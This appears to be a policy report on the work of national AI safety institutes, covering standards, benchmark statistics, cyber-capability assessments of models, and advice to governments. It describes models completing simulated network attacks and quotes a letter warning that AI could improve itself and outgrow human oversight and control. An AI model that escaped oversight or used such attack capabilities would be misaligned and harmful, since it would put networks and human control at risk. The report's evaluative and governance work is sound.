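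*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a paper for NIST, uses the international definition, under which a formal standard is a document that a recognised body approves, that its members agree on by consensus, and that contains rules or guidelines for repeated use. The main international bodies for AI are ISO and IEC, which share a subcommittee called SC 42. National standards organisations send experts to draft the text and then vote on it, which often takes years. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI, and companies can pay an auditor to certify that they meet it.

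Formal standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the official European standard covering it. The company may prove compliance in another way, but following the standard will usually be easier. A few paragraphs that a small institute contributes to such a standard could therefore have much more force than anything it publishes alone, though the institute would have to wait a long time for the standard to take effect and would not control the final text.

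### One American guide, from draft to use

The US centre published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. These benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software can score. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and reflects the centre's experience of testing frontier models with American developers. The centre gave the public 60 days to comment and asked, among other things, which practices evaluators already followed and which were only emerging.

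Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform. It is dated 31 March, the last day for comments. NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can't easily check whose requests it accepted.

By July, Canada's institute was citing the draft of AI 800-2 for good practice in reporting results. The international network published its own guide to automated evaluation the same month. But NIST's list of the centre's announcements, which runs to late November, includes no final version of AI 800-2. The citation is evidence that the draft is being used, though other institutes were always the readers most likely to know about it. The citation is much weaker evidence that companies have changed how they test.

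An earlier guide, AI 800-1, on preventing the misuse of powerful models, seems to have fared worse. The first draft came out in July 2024. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), sent that September, gave the views of a trade association with nearly 400 member companies. The centre then wrote a second draft and took comments until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). That June, the commerce secretary gave the centre a new name and mission. NIST's overview of its AI work in March 2026 doesn't mention AI 800-1, so the two drafts and two consultations may have led to nothing.

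| Document | Subject | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Preventing misuse of powerful models | July 2024; second draft January 2025 | Draft; comments closed March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | 30 January 2026 | Draft; comments closed March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics of benchmark tests | 19 February 2026 | Published |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | March 2026 | Published |
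| SP 2400-801 | How much AI helps people do harmful tasks | 24 November 2026 | Draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

### What a test score means

AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), is probably the most useful of these documents for other testers. It addresses an ambiguity in ordinary test scores. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, an evaluator may want to know how well it does on those particular questions (benchmark accuracy), but more often wants to know how well it would do on all similar questions (generalized accuracy).

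The estimate is about the same in both cases, but the uncertainty isn't. Suppose a test has *n* questions and the model answers each one *K* times. Let *w* be the variance in its results on the same question, and *b* the variance in its success rate from one question to another. The 95% margins of error are roughly:

benchmark accuracy: ±1.96 × √(*w*/*nK*)

generalized accuracy: ±1.96 × √(*b*/*n* + *w*/*nK*)

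In an illustrative test of 100 questions, the variance between repeated answers to the same question (*w*) is 0.06, and the variance between questions (*b*) is 0.08. If the model answers each question once, the 95% margin of error is 4.8 percentage points for its score on those 100 questions and 7.3 points for its score on the wider set they were sampled from. If it answers each question ten times, the margins fall to 1.5 and 5.7 points. More repetition can't bring the second margin below 5.5 points, because the evaluator has still sampled only 100 questions. A small institute that wants to make general statements about a model should therefore pay for writing more questions before it pays for more runs.

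NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could then truthfully advertise that its model scored higher on a benchmark, even though nobody could tell which model was better at the kind of question the benchmark tests.

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that, like the centre's scoring of DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimates ability and difficulty together. They applied it to the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. Its scores were similar to those from simpler methods and had narrower margins of error, but it needs more assumptions. It also showed differences that were not visible in the averages. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both a table task and a logic task, but they answered each logic question less consistently,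 so a user who asked the same one twice was more likely to get two different answers.

### Monitoring and uplift

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains that tests before release mostly take place in controlled conditions and can miss what happens with real users. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that the centre held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six subjects: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with the system, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people.

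The report is mainly a list of unsolved problems. Organisations share too little information about incidents, for example, and experts haven't settled who should monitor a system or how often. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, so the centre spent about ten months, from the workshops to publication, working out what a later guide should cover. That may be worthwhile in a new field, but a small institute would struggle to justify taking that long.

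Staff departures can also make this work fragile. AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 had nine authors in total, four of whom had left NIST by the time AI 800-4 came out. Guidance needs somebody to update it after its authors leave.

The centre's newest draft, SP 2400-801, is about uplift, the extra help that AI gives people with a task such as making a pathogen. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI". Benchmarks measure uplift only indirectly, because they test the model without a person. Randomised trials, in which only some participants can use AI, measure it more directly. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the methodological problems of such trials and possible solutions.

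Trials that measure how much AI helps people with a task can need many participants. If 20% of people succeed without AI and 35% succeed with it, a trial needs about 135 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying 270 people US$50 an hour for an eight-hour day would cost US$108,000, not including the laboratory or supervisors. Most small institutes couldn't run many of these trials, but a good guide would help them judge trials run by others.

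### When the government is the customer

Companies can ignore a guide more easily than they can ignore a large customer. On 18 March 2026 the US centre announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. The agreement concerns USAi, which GSA describes as a platform where federal employees can try AI models before their agencies decide what to buy.

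The centre will choose and interpret benchmarks for the platform and do hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also describes plans for guidelines for assessing a system before an agency uses it and tools to measure how well it works afterwards.

This is promising because it brings testers close to a decision that matters to companies. But NIST's announcement sets no minimum score and no rule for keeping a failing model off the platform. GSA says the goal is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely, so the testers may face pressure to approve products.

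### Guidance from Japan, Singapore and Canada

Japan's institute published two guides in September 2024, about seven months after it opened. One sets out what an evaluation should cover, including harmful output, privacy and security. The other describes how to red-team an AI system. Japanese and American officials have also mapped Japan's AI guidelines for business to NIST's risk framework, so a company following one can see how much of the other it already meets. The mapping can save companies paperwork, but it doesn't show how many follow either document.

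Singapore has put more effort into software and trials with companies. Its government launched a testing toolkit called AI Verify in 2022 and made it open source the following year. Moonshot, which its institute used in the Network's language tests, came later. In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired specialist testing firms with companies that use AI. Those companies had to spend time on the pilot and expose their products to criticism, so their participation is better evidence of demand than a count of downloads.

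Singapore's institute has since published advice on testing complete AI products. As the UK's AI Security Institute summarises it, evaluators should identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment, and measure both the result and how the system reached it. They should also combine fixed scoring rules, AI graders and human judges. The subject suits a country where many companies use AI and few train frontier models.

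The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute published its first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on 8 July 2026, 20 months after the government created the institute. The post recommends that evaluators report five things: the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, how they ran it, exactly which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest. The Network's joint language test does not meet this standard because its scores are anonymous.

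Some of the post's advice is specific. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. To tell two such models apart reliably, an evaluator would need about 1,250 questions per model if each model got different questions. The post doesn't mention that giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one usually takes fewer.

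The institute distinguishes between three audiences when deciding what to disclose. The public should get enough information to understand a result, but nothing that would help an attacker. Trusted bodies such as other institutes can get more under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. The institute also recommends keeping a large share of test questions private, because developers can train on public questions or use them to generate similar ones, and the test then no longer predicts how a model will do on new problems.

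The Canadian advice is sound, but the institute describes it as consistent with AI 800-2 and the Network's guide, so it probably adds little for evaluators who already know those documents. It could achieve more inside the Canadian government, where a short annex to federal contracts could require AI suppliers to report test results under the institute's five headings. If a lawyer and a tester each spent a month writing the annex, it would cost about US$76,000 at the Institute for Progress's rates. The government could then count how many suppliers complied and how often their reports affected a purchase.

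### Cheap to write, quick to age

Longer technical documents cost much more. AI 800-3 has six authors, and if each spent three months on it, the work took a year and a half of staff time, or about US$680,000 at the same rates. That is a fifth of what Canada's institute has left each year after CIFAR's reported share. Writing such documents doesn't require early access to models, but experience with models still matters. AI 800-2 is worth reading largely because the people who wrote it had tested frontier models. An institute that does no testing will soon run out of material for guidance.

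Formal standards take even longer. In March 2025, NIST began a pilot to speed them up with "zero drafts", early texts that a standards body can take over and finish. NIST chose two subjects, the testing of AI systems and the documentation of models and datasets. A year later it had published an outline for each and was still preparing the full drafts.

The delay matters more for some subjects than for others. A formula for a margin of error will still be correct in ten years, but the Network's 2025 finding about token budgets was out of date within a year. A small institute should therefore put lasting methods into formal standards and keep advice about particular models on a web page that it can update quickly.

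Committee work also favours organisations that can pay people to attend for years. Giving a fifth of one tester's time to a committee for three years would cost an institute about US$270,000, and a team of seven would miss that time much more than a large AI company would. Lane describes the American approach to standards as led by the private sector, and NIST expects the US centre to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A delegate from a small institute may therefore have to argue with both the companies and the American government. Lane also warns that governments can use technical standards to keep foreign products out of their markets.

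### Do institutes duplicate the standards bodies?

Some critics think all this work belongs to the existing standards organisations, and IAPS lists this complaint among the challenges for the first institutes. The usual reply is that those organisations lack people who test models. There is some evidence for this. According to a NIST plan cited by Lane, relatively few SC 42 projects dealt with measurement, and none covered how to measure the effects of deployed AI systems on society.

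The reply is convincing for an institute that tests models itself, but much less so for one like Canada's, which has no documented model runs in the Network's joint tests. Canada's researchers do know first-hand where AI graders fail in Farsi and Cantonese, and that knowledge would improve a standard on multilingual testing.

Institutes and their host agencies have also begun to duplicate each other's guidance. In 2026 the US centre drafted AI 800-2, and the Network published a guide on much the same subject. NIST then released another evaluation framework, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. The documents differ in scope, but a hospital that wants to test a chatbot now has to work out which one to use.

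Canada could also avoid repeating work on deepfakes. NIST planned to release a kit for forensic examiners in September 2026, with tools, data and a benchmark reliable enough for use in court. CIFAR's courts project is building a detection tool for a closely related purpose. The Canadian team could test its tool on NIST's benchmark and spend the time it saved on French-language recordings, or on the needs of people without lawyers.

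### Finding out whether anyone follows the guidance

Lane finds no formal or shared method for measuring whether standards development achieves its goals, such as innovation and trust. A NIST advisory committee had recommended in February 2024 that the agency develop suitable measures. Lane suggests tracing each step from money and staff to the intended result, and comparing organisations that a standard affects with similar ones it doesn't. A full randomised trial can be extremely expensive, but a study using existing data can cost much less. Lane also notes that a standard may fail because people haven't heard of it or because it doesn't suit them; publicity would help only in the first case.

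A small institute could start with a simple count of how many evaluation reports follow its guidance. For Canada's advice, one person could read 50 public evaluation reports from before July 2026 and 50 from afterwards, and count how many give confidence intervals and disclose conflicts of interest. At half an hour per report, this would take 50 hours. An improvement wouldn't prove that Canada had caused it, because the US centre and the Network gave similar advice in the same year. The institute would have to ask the evaluators which guidance they had read and what they would have reported without it.

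## Advising government and publishing findings

Guides and standards help people who already know how to test AI, but a minister, a bank regulator or the head of a hospital needs someone to explain what a test result means for a decision they have to make. Explaining results takes little computing power and no early access to models, so a team of five to fifteen experts can do a lot of it even if it runs few tests itself.

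### From a test result to a decision

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. In one of ten runs, it completed "The Last Ones", the UK's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

"One in ten" may sound reassuring to a minister, so an adviser first has to turn it into something closer to the real danger. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attacks succeeds is:

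1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A criminal who used the model against ten similar companies would have a 65% chance of breaking into at least one. The adviser also has to explain how uncertain that figure is. With only ten runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%, which puts the criminal's chance of at least one break-in between 18% and 99%. The simulated network also had no defenders, whereas a real company might notice the attack and stop it.

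The minister will then want to know how much time is left. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this test, in April, and Anthropic kept the model off general sale. About three months later, Moonshot was preparing to let anyone download a model that could sometimes complete the test. An official who understood the April result therefore had about three months to prepare before criminals could get a similar, if less reliable, tool.

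Different audiences need different versions of a finding. A cyber defence agency needs the technical details, possibly in secret. A bank regulator needs to know which weaknesses banks should check for, and a minister needs a few options with costs and a deadline. Publication reaches everyone else, including companies that no agency will brief. But a finding makes nobody safer until someone with power acts on it, for example by making departments replace old software, which an institute can't order.

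Speed matters at every step. The two institutes published their Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, a week after the model's release. Moonshot had planned to release the weights by 27 July, so the assessment gave defenders very little time, but it was more useful than the US centre's report on GLM-5.3, which came out about three weeks after the weights.

### What a small team can do

According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), American policymakers get few briefings because the government has too few experts, and the briefings they do get tend to be general and sanitised. This leaves some important questions unanswered, such as whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

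A small institute could answer some of these questions for its own country. It could read each major test that a larger institute publishes, write two pages on what the results mean for that country, and brief the few agencies most likely to need it. If it did this for 12 models a year at five days each, and answered 40 other requests at one day each, the work would take 100 days, or 20 weeks of one employee's time. That would cost about US$175,000 at IFP's full rate of US$454,000 a year.

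The institute could also prepare for a crisis. A list of contacts at the central bank, the health ministry and the cyber agency costs almost nothing, but someone has to keep it current. The team could agree in advance which results would justify an urgent warning, so that nobody has to argue about the threshold when a dangerous model comes out.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that the UK institute help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. A small institute could use its few experts to write such requirements for one sector, such as electricity, and leave the testing to the firms.

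A team that never tests anything will give worse advice over time, because its members won't know what to ask about other people's results. A team of seven might reasonably have one person who mainly advises and six who mainly test, provided the adviser can occasionally take part in a test.

### Mythos: a fast institute and an unprepared government

The UK institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. In Washington, by contrast, IFP reports that the White House hurriedly set up a task force in those same weeks, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. IFP says the US government was "largely unprepared", despite more than a year of warnings that AI was approaching Mythos Preview's level of hacking ability.

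The comparison between Britain and America shows that a prepared team with access to a new model can publish an assessment of it within a week. It does not prove that Britain was ready, and America was not, because only Britain had a well-funded institute. IFP's account makes it plausible, though, that American officials improvised because too few people had the job of tracking such models and explaining them.

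But the British evidence, which covers one institute's output, is not directly comparable to the American evidence, which covers a whole government's reaction. IFP wrote its account to argue for a larger budget, so it had no reason to dwell on what went well. IFP also mentions a year of warnings, which suggests that the government lacked more than information.

The US centre had another problem at the time that more money would not have prevented. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

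The American government also acted fairly quickly once it was alarmed. On 5 May the US centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as part of a sharp change in White House policy. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a secret process for measuring models' hacking abilities and asked developers to share the most capable models up to 30 days before wider release.

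Britain may have been less prepared than the institute's speed suggests. In late November, a cyberattack took Department for Work and Pensions services offline. Investigations were still under way, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers. He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, seven months after the institute published its findings on Mythos.

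The comparison therefore can't show whether any British bank or ministry was safer because of the institute.

### The letter to Burnham

There is better evidence for a later piece of advice. On 29 November 2026, the UK institute's directors sent the prime minister a four-page letter on the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Their main concern was that companies now use AI to build their next models, which appears to be speeding up development.

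They wrote that it is highly uncertain how far this will go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them. Another passage, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), describes current safety techniques as significantly limited, with no reliable evidence that they will be good enough for much more capable systems.

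The institute's own tests supplied part of the evidence. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute once found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months.

The AI Security Institute published a plain-language explanation, *Technical primer*, on the same day as the letter. The primer defines recursive self-improvement and describes the feedback loop behind it, in which each generation of models speeds up the work of building a better one. It also points out that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow. A small institute could write a similar document for its own ministers or adapt this one.

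Burnham spoke about the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the MP who questioned him (Byrne, 2026), he read out the passage on uncertainty, then added in his own words that the prospect of self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the institute. A warning can easily lose its caveats this way. An adviser can't entirely prevent that, but publishing the letter at least let readers check the original wording.

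The government's response had several parts:

- Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.
- He proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. They cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial.
- He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing by the institute.
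- The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), includes no new legal duty for developers to share their models, but it offers the institute's expertise to other countries. Canada could accept that offer immediately to get the joint test it has so far only agreed to explore.

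The letter was only one of the causes. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. The announcement's £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence came from an earlier Budget, and the cyber reviews followed the attack on the pensions department. Burnham also told the committee that people at the AI companies had asked for intervention.

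Still, he named the institute as one source of his decision to speak out, read its words to Parliament and asked it to publish them. Few institutes have such direct evidence of their influence. If four people spent a week on the letter, it cost about US$35,000 at IFP's rates, though a prime minister might have listened less to an institute that had not done three years of testing.

A small institute could write four pages just as cheaply, but it would find it harder to get a prime minister to read them. Its success may depend on whether officials have found its earlier, less dramatic advice useful.

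### Did the US centre stop publishing?

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The centre was to continue testing and share its results inside the government.

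Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) had an important role in testing. But he argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

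The White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in its comments to the press. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. In November the White House sent the Associated Press a statement about Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", but did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The centre still publishes some of its research, although *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that it has stopped. It published assessments of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and Kimi K3 on 23 July, and a report on GLM-5.3 in September. NIST also lists guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI, as well as the November draft on uplift.

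All three of those assessments cover Chinese models. The instruction may have applied only to American ones, or officials may have lifted it by mid-July. Either way, it changed the centre's public output less than the headlines suggest, because the centre's earlier assessments under its 2025 name also covered Chinese models.

The centre already kept most of its work secret. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, according to the Miami Herald, but NIST's list of announcements shows only a handful of published assessments. Americans therefore know much more about their government's view of DeepSeek than about its view of the models most of them use.

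### Secrecy and its costs

A safety institute has good reasons to keep some findings secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and a developer that expects public criticism may stop sharing unreleased models. Tests that use intelligence about foreign weapons programmes can't be published in full.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the American government will not publish its method for vetting frontier models before release, and that only selected companies will know the details. A hospital that wants to rely on the vetting therefore can't find out what it covers.

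The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that this invites suspicion whatever the result. Critics may attribute a pass to the company's friends in the White House and a failure to its enemies there. Cato would keep secret only the details that could help an attacker.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The executive order lets the director of the NSA help set the secret threshold for a dangerous model and then decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with the right expertise can check the decision. Readers could allow for the set-up mistake in the UK's Zero Energy test only because the institute disclosed it.

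### Mandates, money and the host ministry

A government can also weaken an institute without suppressing any particular finding. The commerce secretary changed the US centre's purpose in June 2025. Many of its current tasks come from the AI Action Plan, whose recommendations, IFP notes, don't legally bind the agencies. The centre has had no permanent director since Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now does the job as well.

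Its independence from the White House has become doubtful too. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might soften its findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the move could bring it influence and money.

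The British case suggests that both could be right. The UK institute also moved closer to its head of government when it joined the Cabinet Office in July, and four months later its directors had the prime minister's attention. But Burnham agreed with their warning and wanted it published, and a prime minister who disliked a warning could withhold it.

An institute's host ministry may also want the AI industry to grow. Canada and Australia put their institutes in their industry departments, and the US centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Canada's institute has an agreement to test models with Cohere, one of the country's best-known AI companies. If the institute found a serious fault, it would report it to officials whose job includes helping such companies succeed.

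Moving to another ministry may only partly solve this. The UK institute's new ministry isn't responsible for industry, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also has a post in the business department. In September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of Parliament's science committee, asked him how the government would handle another conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's former AI adviser, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while staying on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

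### Law, publication and outside advisers

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main weakness | Likely cost to a small institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law establishing the institute | A minister closing or redirecting it alone | Slow to pass, and doesn't guarantee a budget | Mostly officials' and legislators' time |
| A duty to publish | Officials quietly burying a finding | Developers may share less | A few days of work per test |
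| Outside advisers | Poor methods and unnoticed political pressure | They can't make anyone act | About US$50,000 a year for five people |

A law would give an institute the most lasting protection. The bill to put the US centre into law would make it harder for one commerce secretary to change its purpose. It would not protect the centre from a Congress that withheld its money, and a badly written law could require testers to keep checking for outdated risks. A law also might not give an institute the power to demand access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the UK institute would need legislation to get that power, and that it went without early access for 17 days after the White House intervened.

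A duty to publish is quicker to arrange because a minister can accept it in an institute's founding agreement. The institute could promise that, within 60 days of finishing each test, it will publish either a summary or a notice that it is withholding the results, with the reason and a date for reviewing the decision. Developers would still have time to fix a weakness before publication. In the US, such a notice would have settled the argument about whether the centre had stopped publishing, and why.

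Developers might object to such a duty, and they can refuse access to their models. A small institute that has no early access to frontier models has little to lose if they do. It does not need developers' goodwill to test open-weight models or systems its own government is buying.

Outside advisers can notice problems that staff can't raise in public. The Federation of American Scientists wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the secret American process. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't rely on AI developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision.

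Small countries have fewer independent experts, so Canada might need to recruit some of its advisers in Britain or Australia. Five advisers each working ten days a year at US$1,000 a day would cost US$50,000 a year. They would need the right to publish their own annual opinion, because a panel that can only advise in private depends on the same minister as the institute does.

A small institute should first ask for a duty to publish its findings. This costs little, can begin this year, and would make later attempts to interfere visible to the legislators who could pass a law.

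### Have small institutes changed policy?

There is little public evidence that Canada, Japan, Singapore or Australia has changed a policy because of its institute's advice. Canada's government promised its institute another C$50 million, which suggests that ministers value it but doesn't show that they followed any of its advice. Japan's institute warned that GLM-5.3 was much better than its predecessor at writing attack code, but publishing a warning is only an early step toward a policy decision. A Singaporean minister has presented the Network's language tests as part of her government's work on AI but hasn't tied them to a new rule. Australia's institute opened only in 2026.

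A lack of visible influence on policy is weak evidence that the institutes have failed. Much of their advice is confidential, and ministers rarely say which official persuaded them. An institute may also have its greatest effect when it talks a government out of a bad idea, in which case there is no new policy to announce.

Nobody outside government can tell whether the money spent on advice is well spent. Each institute could keep a log of whom it advised, what the recipient had planned to do beforehand and what they did afterwards. At 20 minutes per entry, 50 entries would take about 17 hours a year. The institute could publish the log after a delay, with secret entries removed, and outside advisers could ask a few recipients whether they remember events the same way.
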